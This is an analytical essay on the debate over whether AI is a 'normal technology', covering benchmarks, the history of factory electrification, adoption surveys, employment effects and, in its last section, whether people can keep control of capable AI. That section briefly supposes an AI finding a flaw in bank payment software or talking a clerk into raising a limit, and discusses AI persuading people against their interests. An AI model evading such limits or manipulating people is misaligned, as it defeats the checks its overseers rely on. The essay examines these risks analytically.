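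Narayanan replied that he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would make agents reliable, but he made a sizeable concession in accepting that the gap could close quickly. The comparison with cars shows that learning is slow when a system must learn mostly from its own damaging mistakes, and Cotra was asking whether future systems would have to learn that way.

### What an exam score leaves out

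GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. Narayanan points out in his slides that a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions. The exam tests how well people recall and apply legal knowledge, which language models are good at, but it hardly tests the skills that are difficult to measure in a standard format. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure.

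Narayanan and Kapoor think the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark tend to matter less. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because each request has a right answer. Legal filings are harder to score because two good lawyers may disagree about how to argue a case, yet automating the writing of them would change the profession far more. Forecasts that rest on benchmarks have the same problem. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but its question defined parity by exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science.

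A test score can overstate how well a product works in practice. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. The tool had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This information helped it predict sepsis in old records, but a doctor who has already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis doesn't need the warning.

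In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three people who wrote *AI 2027* agreed that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is at work. They disagreed about how large the overstatement is. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

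Long projects are replacing exams as impressive demonstrations of AI, but they also have faults. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, objected that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

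### Forty years of the electric motor

Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is the history of the dynamo, or electric generator, as the economic historian Paul David told it. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building and drove all the machines. Edison was selling electricity in Manhattan by the early 1880s, and motors were driving factory machinery soon afterwards. But according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900. Devine (1983) puts their share of capacity at about 78% by 1929.

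Productivity gains came later still. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, found that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

Much of the delay came from the buildings. Owners had factories that still worked, so many added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting. This arrangement, known as group drive, kept most of the old layout. In the 1920s firms built new plants in which every machine had its own motor. They could then arrange the machines on one floor in the order that materials passed through them, and alter one department without stopping the others. The walls could also be lighter, because they no longer had to hold up heavy overhead shafts.

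David and Wright also give causes that had little to do with reorganisation. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, when large regional utilities took over from small suppliers. Industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Firms were also investing heavily. The forty years therefore included a long wait for cheap power. It isn't obvious that AI has an equivalent, since anyone with a browser can use a new model the day it is released.

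*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) strengthens this doubt. It compares industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, in American counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, productivity in the energy-intensive industries was already pulling ahead by 1900, and these industries had changed their equipment and mix of workers within about ten years of electricity's arrival. When the comparison left out location, the familiar long lag reappeared. Electricity raised productivity quickly where power was cheap and useful, even though its effect across the country was slow. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* likewise finds that North Carolina factories that electrified became more productive than those that didn't, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

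In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has removed one barrier, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, because habits and organisations still have to change. The hydropower study, however, suggests that factories could reorganise fairly quickly once doing so was profitable. If so, the dynamo is a weaker precedent for a forty-year delay than the essay implies.

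Factory electrification is also a weak precedent for gradual change. Manufacturing productivity rose by about 76% in the 1920s, and its growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. A technology could have little noticeable effect on a country for decades and then have most of its effects within ten years.

### How much time a faster step saves

A short formula shows why a very capable system can have a small effect. If AI speeds up a share p of a workflow by a factor of s, and everything else takes as long as before, the total time becomes this fraction of the original:

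(1 − p) + p/s

This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to explain why firms drop human checks. A building permit, for example, might take 100 days. The builder spends 30 days on drawings and forms, then 45 days answering queries from engineers and neighbours. A council official spends 15 days reviewing the case, and the law requires 10 days of public notice.

If AI does the drawings and forms ten times as fast, then p = 0.3 and s = 10, and the permit takes 73 days instead of 100. A model that works a hundred times as fast would save less than three more days. If an agent also handles the queries, with s still at 10, p rises to 0.75 and the permit takes 32.5 days. If the council lets an agent review the case as well, p rises to 0.9 and the permit takes 19 days.

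The number of steps AI can take over therefore matters much more than how well it does the ones it already has. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that AI usually speeds up parts of a workflow that are not the bottleneck, because earlier technologies have captured most of the easy gains and regulation or other outside constraints make the rest hard to get. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

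People who expect faster change think that agents will raise p by taking over the bottlenecks. This is plausible for the 45 days of queries in the permit example, which mostly require persistence and few mistakes, so measurements of agents' reliability are directly relevant there. Even a perfectly reliable agent would need the council's permission to take over the official's part, which takes 15 days, and no agent can shorten the public notice.

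The *AI 2027* team accepts this reasoning for systems that precede "strong AGI", by which the joint statement means AI that can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best people. They agree that until then, automating one part of a job leaves another part as the bottleneck. Afterwards, AI would be better than people at moving to whatever task remained. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to make current estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. In the formula's terms, p would approach 1 almost everywhere, except in steps whose length is fixed by law.

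The formula also holds the other steps constant, when they could become slower or faster. If every builder in town can produce an application in three days, the official may receive so many that he takes 40 days over each. Narayanan and Kapoor see something similar in law and scientific research, where rivals use AI to outdo each other and society gains little. The council could also speed things up by rewriting the whole procedure, for example by running the public notice alongside the review, much as factory owners eventually got rid of the shaft.

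A list of tasks can also mislead. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. In his slides, Narayanan cites projections that the profession will grow for decades, though apparently no one has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI. He takes this as a hint that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, in which case estimates of p that add up tasks will be too high.

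### Effects begin when people use the system

Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people found it disappointing. In their September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor told these new sympathisers that they had probably misunderstood the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on society to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

Restating their core view, they argued that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. A long chain of causes connects the two, and individuals, firms and governments can intervene at many points along it. Many limits on an AI system's power, such as laws and the need for real-world data, lie outside the system, so it would not remove them by improving its own design.

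Some users face far fewer steps than others. A hospital that wants to use AI must buy a product, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator, while a criminal needs to do none of this. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. Thompson accepted their account of the labour market but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They answered that their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society prepares, and that it had never relied on slow diffusion.

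AI companies are another exception. Cotra's main fear was that they would use their best systems mostly to speed up AI research, with little visible effect elsewhere until very late. This would be deployment, but within an organisation that writes its own rules and badly wants the result. Narayanan thought it unlikely because he believed much of the necessary learning has to happen through wider use.

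### Could the thesis turn out to be false?

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis almost tautological, which invites the objection that nothing could count against it. The objection applies to one part of the thesis, that a capability nobody uses has no effects. This is close to true by definition, so it can't be tested, and it implies nothing about dates. But the claim that each step takes years, and that better models do little to shorten it, could easily be false.

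*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for inferring from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies, and from this continuity that AI is normal. Effects might be gradual only at first. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the lack of economic upheaval so far as proof that AI is normal. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Both expected the world of early 2029 to look much like the present, so for now a stable labour market is not evidence for one view over the other.

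Evidence about the mechanisms can arrive sooner. Narayanan told Cotra that the speed limit was testable, although it was too broad for a yes-or-no forecasting question and would take some judgement to assess. Between them, the debate and the joint statement contain a fairly specific list of findings that he, or he and Kapoor together, would count against their view:

- Skills that a model learned in games transfer well to open-ended tasks, or developers build truly convincing simulations of such tasks.
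- Developers produce a real-world skill mostly in the laboratory, such as driving, or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client.
- A small team builds an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- A general personal assistant that can send emails and book flights works out of the box in 2025 or 2026, well enough that people want to use it.
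- AI companies give their own systems broad authority, for example to lead teams, decide on purchases and move large sums of money.
- Strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, in which case the joint statement accepts that the normal technology view has failed or is no longer useful.

This list answers the criticism that the thesis can't be tested. But it is hard to reconcile with the guide's advice that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should make nobody more sceptical, because most of the items are breakthroughs in capability. The forecast can hold even if models get better at mathematics or exams, but it depends heavily on few models gaining the ability to become reliable at messy work without years of practice at it.

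Some predictions that both camps shared have already proved wrong. The joint statement of November 2025 said that, before strong AGI, AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods, and that in early 2029 it would still not discover new science independently. Six months later, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter described agents that worked for very long periods on certain tasks, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents, with some human steering, solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Because both camps made these mistakes, they don't in themselves favour *AI 2027*. The mistakes were also about software and mathematics, where a computer can check the work and failure does little harm. The essay's own account of AlphaZero would lead one to expect the fastest progress in such fields.

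In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that he was not very worried about recursive self-improvement. In November Kapoor and colleagues announced a non-profit laboratory, STABL, to gather evidence on self-improvement, the pace of diffusion and the bottlenecks between capabilities and their effects. The laboratory might be most useful if it measured p in the same few hundred workflows every year and stated in advance how fast a rise would be too fast for a normal technology. The personal assistant needs no such preparation as a test, because the deadline in Cotra's question was the end of 2026 and Narayanan had said what would change his mind. He said that if the half-dozen barriers to such an assistant were overcome within a year or two, even for one application, his evaluation would change significantly.

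## How fast AI is spreading: the measurements and the dispute

To test a forecast that AI will take decades to change society, researchers need to measure what people do with AI as well as what it can do. An assistant that books flights reliably, for example, could go on sale years before most people let it book one. Both sides of the argument cite the finding that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%.

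The 40% figure comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which used nationally representative surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64. Narayanan and Kapoor replied, in a passage that *AI is not normal technology* quotes, that the comparison with the PC ignores how many hours people spend with each technology and how much more a PC cost. They pointed out that AI was assisting only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and suggested that by some measures it might have spread much more slowly than the PC.

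The study partly supports the point about cost. At work, where employers usually paid for the computers, generative AI had spread about as fast as PCs had. It was ahead only when the researchers also counted use at home, where the price of a machine probably mattered most. But AI has since pulled ahead at work too. Use there reached about 44% in a third of the time PCs took, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which continues the same surveys. AI's low price helps explain its fast spread but isn't evidence against it. Scott Alexander, a doctor who worked on *AI 2027*, makes a similar reply in the AI Futures Project essay.

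The point about hours is harder to answer. It depends on separating four things that people often run together when they talk about adoption.

### From access to saved time

People have access to AI if they could use it, for instance because their employer pays for it. The number of users is the number of people who used it in a given period. Intensity is how much they use it and for what, and changed output is whether they or their employers produce more or better work as a result. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people cite access figures as if they measured diffusion.

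Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, combined several surveys for the Federal Reserve. In late 2025, about 78% of the American labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to TechInformed's summary of the note, but only about 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. Generative AI saved only about 2.0% of all working hours in the same quarter, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, found a similar pattern in conversations with executives a year later. Companies were spending billions of dollars on AI tools for their staff, but most had not worked out what to do next.

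Surveys of businesses disagree widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes one in which a representative sample of American businesses report whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the overall rate, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) breaks it down by firm size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses the same survey but gives more weight to firms with more employees.

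For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) compares the Census figures with the payments company Ramp's count of customers that paid for an AI product in a given month, and with a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by the consultancy McKinsey.

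| What the figure counts | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Early October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| The same, for firms with 250 or more employees | 40.7% | Average of six surveys to October 2026 | Willison |
| US firms using AI, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
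| Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | 55.9% | September 2026 | Benaich |
| Firms in four countries that use AI, according to executives | 69% | Published February 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| People who report regular AI use somewhere in their organisation | Nearly 90% | May to June 2026 | Benaich |

The Census figure is the best guide to a typical American business, which is small. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, where some use of AI is to be expected. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp figure as more than half of all businesses, but the figure covers only businesses whose payments Ramp can see. Business size explains only part of the disagreement. Weighting by employment raises the Census rate for late 2025 from 18% to 32%, still far below the 78% from the survey of executives.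 Managers may not know whether their staff use AI, and some people who answer surveys want to sound up to date.

Business adoption is growing quickly on the Census measure, from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in October 2026. That is slightly more than firms had expected. In the first half of 2026, between 20% and 23% planned to be using AI within six months. In 2023, by contrast, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%, according to TechInformed's account of a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

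Longer comparisons need care because in November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function. The measured rate jumped from about 10% to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording, so a chart joining the two series would show a misleading boom. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", which may again make earlier and later figures hard to compare.

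### How much people use it

In August 2026, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs, according to Harvard University's tracker. It assisted with 5.3% of all working hours and saved 2.1%. If people who use AI at work keep ordinary hours, each uses it for about five hours in a 40-hour week and saves about two. The average across all workers is low mainly because most of them don't use it at all.

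These figures were higher in May, when 45.2% of workers used generative AI and it took up 6.3% of working hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). The surveys average about 4,500 people each, so chance would seldom produce a fall of nearly five points. August holidays or a change in who answered might explain the fall, and a single survey is not enough to show that use has stopped growing.

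A Gallup poll of 23,717 American employees in February 2026 found that half used AI at work at some point in the year, but only 28% did so daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Executives, whose enthusiasm often drives adoption, use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week in Yotzov and colleagues' survey. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it, even though the rest do very similar work.

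Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking evidence on how intensively people use AI is from 2025. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year, yet fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. GPT-5 then introduced a switch that automatically chooses the model for the user. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that the use of thinking models rose "dramatically" as a result, so the 1% figure is out of date.

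This episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a new capability has little effect until someone builds a good product around it. But it also shows that some barriers to diffusion are easy to remove. A software update chose the model for users, so hundreds of millions of people didn't need years to learn when to choose a better one, as the low figure could have suggested they would.

### More code, and somewhat more software

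Heavy use doesn't guarantee more finished work. Programming is the best place to look for a change in output, because programmers took up AI early and face few regulations. The computer scientist Cal Newport surveyed more than 300 developers for *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* and found that most had moved from writing code to instructing agents.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. That is a large gain with no obvious loss of quality, but developers under such orders have a reason to split their work into smaller requests, and a firm may never bother to reverse a change that nobody needed.

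Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked beyond coding to the software that reaches users. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite what is apparently the same research, covering 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They report eight times as many lines of code and 30% more releases.

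They explain the difference by comparing software development to a sandwich, with coding as the middle layer. Developers decide what to build, write the code, then test it and take responsibility for the result. AI has reduced the time spent on coding, but someone still has to find out what customers need and answer for the product if it fails. Earlier studies put coding at between 9% and 61% of developers' time. By Amdahl's law, if coding took up 23% of the work and AI made it instantaneous, output would rise by 30%.

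Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better models to remove the outer layers. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it to make that decision equally well, so a firm gains an advantage only from the harder decisions that people still make. They also think the number of software engineers may grow, because people buy much more software when it gets cheaper.

Their account fits the figures, but the gap between code and releases could also be temporary. Firms may not yet have reorganised their testing, much as factory owners at first used electric motors to turn the old shafts. If agents do more of the checking, releases could start to catch up with the code. Narayanan and Kapoor reply partly that society can choose to keep people accountable through laws and professional norms, but this is a recommendation, which release counts cannot confirm.

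### Jobs and the wider economy

The same essay argues that most reports of mass layoffs caused by AI are misleading. In March 2025, New York State added a box to its layoff notices for employers to tick if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one company had, and the 46 workers it laid off were about 0.2% of all those laid off. Employers may be reluctant to tell the state that AI caused layoffs, but many seem willing to say so elsewhere. In a survey Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble.

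Another survey in their essay is harder to fit into the normal technology view. Of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large workforce cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had done so because of AI they had put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the difference as evidence of hype. But the workers still lost their jobs, so expectations about AI can affect employment before companies deploy it.

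AI seems more likely to reduce hiring than to cause dismissals. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Federal Reserve economists showing that employment of American software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that would leave employment about 9% lower. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

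Yet Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, points out that 95.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment over six months. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. This result and the gap for young workers can both be right. A firm of 100 people that usually replaces five leavers with five graduates could hire five experienced workers instead. Its total would stay the same, but five graduates would have to look elsewhere. The gap could also have causes other than AI, since an occupation's exposure to AI doesn't show that its employers are using it.

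Evidence of higher productivity across the economy is weaker still. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. Construction adds to GDP before anyone uses the data centres. Furman called the signs that AI is making people more productive "debatable and not large".

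Workers' reports of saved time are consistent with his view. If people turned all the time they saved into equally valuable work, output would be about 2% higher. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, that is roughly half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in productivity growth. People may also spend some of the saved time on things other than work, which would make the gain smaller.

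### The case that diffusion is fast

Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked for AI adoption in the wrong places. Their evidence of slow adoption came largely from tools such as Epic's sepsis predictor, which a whole hospital has to adopt, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anybody. On this view, the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and cautious institutions learn of it later. Alexander cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He adds that he and his colleagues often type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether they have missed anything.

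Narayanan and Kapoor cite a contrary survey by the American Medical Association. Most doctors used AI, but often for mundane jobs such as transcribing notes, and in 2024 only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. The gap between 12% and 76% is too wide for both surveys to have measured the same behaviour. The two sides differ less over what doctors should do, since Narayanan and Kapoor also think a chatbot is useful for catching errors. It would help to know how often a chatbot's answer changes the treatment.

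Official data give Alexander some support. In early October 2026, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, above the national rate of 24.6%. Heavy regulation has therefore not kept the sector behind the rest of the economy. But a clinic that uses AI only to write its newsletter counts as a user, so the figures are weak evidence about riskier uses.

Alexander also doubts that hours are the right measure of importance. He notes that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. News outlets suggested in April 2025 that something like this had happened in the Trump administration, which denied it. Even if that example is wrong, the general point is sound, because a tenth of a lawyer's hours could include all the decisions that matter to a client, or none of them.

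He suggests looking instead at how much people will pay. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026). Curiosity alone can't easily explain a twelvefold rise in a year, because customers who find a product useless can stop paying. But quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and some of the revenue may have come from customers who left other AI companies. Revenue also doesn't measure how much users gain from AI. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's worldwide sales would be $68 billion a year, equal to only about 0.2% of American GDP.

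Alexander's most ambitious argument is that capable AI could remove the barriers to its own adoption. AI companies would first use their systems to build much better ones, which could then help refit factories and persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. An AI that works like a human assistant also needs little integration, because a law firm, for example, already knows how to give work to a paralegal.

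The claim about assistants is already partly true, and it helps explain how chatbots entered offices without a formal decision to adopt them. The claim about factories and bureaucracies depends on recursive self-improvement, so today's adoption figures can't test it. It also treats red tape as mainly a shortage of intelligence. But some rules exist because people want a hearing before a decision affects them, and a better argument from a machine may not persuade them to give that up.

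### What normal adoption looks like

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology studies, thinks by contrast that the adoption of generative AI has been "totally normal" so far. In a talk to historians, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), he drew on decades of sociology to explain that people adopt technologies by hearing about them and learning from one another. Hype encourages people to experiment, but they keep only what they find useful. A few early adopters show what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is easy to use and its value is obvious. Vinsel also told the historians that AI is clearly useful for their research.

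Vinsel's account would predict Bick and colleagues' finding that workers doing very similar jobs differ in whether they use AI. It would also predict the public's slow start with agents. *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem* (Olson, 2026) reports that Uber and Uber Eats handled 320 million trips during the week of Halloween in 2026, of which agents arranged 500 food deliveries and four rides, or about one trip in 635,000. But it also reports that Meta's Muse agent reached 10 million users in the United States and Canada within about six weeks. Plenty of people are willing to try an agent, but ordering a ride is already easy, and few seem to need help with it.

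Vinsel's account describes how adoption happens but doesn't predict how long it will take. People could learn from early adopters over three years or thirty, and either would look normal. He also mentions an exception that matters for speed, which is that managers can decide to adopt a technology and require their staff to use it. In He and colleagues' study, one order from management changed how all 802 developers worked, without each of them first having to be persuaded by a colleague.

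### Which measurements favour which side

The number of users, the Census trend and AI companies' revenue all support Alexander's view. Generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than the PC did, so Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that it might have spread much more slowly now looks doubtful. They could still be right about intensity of use, but to show that, they would need to know how many hours people spent at PCs in the mid-1980s.

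Measurements of time saved, total employment and productivity favour Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI has hundreds of millions of users but only small measured effects. Both sides expected small effects at this stage, however, so this support is weaker than it looks. The evidence from software fits neither side's view well. Software releases have risen far less than the amount of code written, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but a 30% rise in releases in a few years is fast for a technology whose main effects they expect to take decades.

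The trend in time saved would be more informative than the current level, but it is still too short to settle the dispute. Generative AI saved American workers about 1.4% of their hours in late 2024 and 2.1% in August 2026. The saving will reach 10% in about 2046 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or in about 2033 if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Both projections fit the two measurements equally well. The saving was already about 2.2% in early 2026, so growth looks more like the slower path, but a few more surveys could change that.

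The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey also expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over three years and to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Productivity gains of that size by 2029 would be well within the range of a normal technology. Gains several times larger would suggest firms were reorganising much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

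## Intelligence, power and control in the normal technology view

Parts II and III of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argue that people can stay in control of AI systems far more advanced than today's. Most of that argument doesn't depend on slow adoption, so it could hold even if firms reorganised around AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. It begins with a critique of the concept of intelligence.

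### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject a picture common among writers who worry about superintelligence, which ranks species by intelligence and places a future AI far beyond humans. They argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to put different species on one scale. They also think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure, because what matters to society is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People get most of their power from technology. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. In their view, modern humans already look "superintelligent" compared with those ancestors, and AI is one more tool that adds to human power.

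Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But people lose control only if capable systems also acquire a great deal of power and use it against human interests. Those who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to align it. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of alignment as the main defence and hope instead to limit the power that systems acquire.

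Suppose a bank uses a model to draft payments, and its payment software rejects any draft above £1,000. A better model will write better drafts, but it can't get a larger payment through, because the bank's software sets the limit. However, a clever enough system might find a flaw in that software or talk a clerk into raising the limit. So the argument also depends on how far AI can outdo the people and programs that guard against it.

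Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with AI's help. Chess programs beat people, and a person who teams up with one can hardly do better than follow its moves, but Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which most work doesn't require. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts, and people keep control of the whole.

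Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project answer the complaint about definitions with a joke paper from 2017, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on the measure, but a jumbo jet is larger on any sensible one. Likewise, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein. This reply seems right, though Alexander isn't sure how much it matters, since Narayanan and Kapoor go on to discuss dangerously capable systems anyway.

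*AI is not normal technology* makes the more damaging objection that the claim is true almost by construction. If the unit of comparison is a person plus an AI, every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the person. The essay also casts doubt on how much speed explains, since human methods for predicting protein structure levelled off at about 40% accuracy, while the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

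The objection matters most for control. A manager who approves plans they can't evaluate is part of a very capable team but adds nothing beyond approval. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on people remaining able to judge what the AI proposes, or at least to limit the damage when they can't.

### Two predictions about human limits

The essay makes two predictions that would help test whether human ability is close to a ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI not to meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams with simple software. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that most of the remaining error in both areas is due to chance, and that the best people have already eliminated most of the error that can be avoided.

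Squared error, a common way to score forecasts, can illustrate such a ceiling. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For events that really have a 70% chance, a forecaster who always says 70% will average 0.21, the best possible score, and one who always says 60% will average 0.22. If the best human teams were already at 0.22, even a perfect machine would barely beat them.

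But the limit on accuracy depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose that half of those events have a 95% chance and the other half 45%, and that a better analyst can tell which are which. The analyst would average about 0.15, below the supposed minimum of 0.21. Some of the error attributed to chance may therefore come from missing information.

Alexander sees no reason why the limit of forecasting should be exactly the human level, and he argues from history. An observer in 1980 might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and the site Metaculus later did better still by combining many people's forecasts. Alexander concedes, though, that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may not leave much room for improvement.

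*AI is not normal technology* reports figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind superforecasters. At recent rates, that gap is roughly a year of progress, and the institute projects that models will draw level by mid-2027. The essay concludes that events are already falsifying Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The evidence so far is suggestive, but that conclusion is premature, because drawing level would be consistent with the prediction. If the models then stayed level for years, that would be good evidence for a ceiling. To refute the prediction, AI would have to clearly outperform trained teams. Narayanan and Kapoor also left open how much to allow for well-known human weaknesses, such as poor calibration, and someone should settle that before the models catch up.

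On persuasion, the same essay cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, tailoring its arguments to the individual, was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates. The result is striking for a model now several generations old, but it doesn't test the prediction, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same complaint about earlier experiments, in which researchers asked people whether they believed a claim or persuaded them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly. *AI is not normal technology* also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. The harm in those cases is as grave as possible, but they don't show how a chatbot compares with a manipulative human, or how far the chatbots caused the deaths.

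Researchers can't ethically test whether a model can persuade volunteers to ruin themselves. They could test persuasion with smaller stakes by having models and trained salespeople try to convince volunteers to take the worse of two real cash offers.

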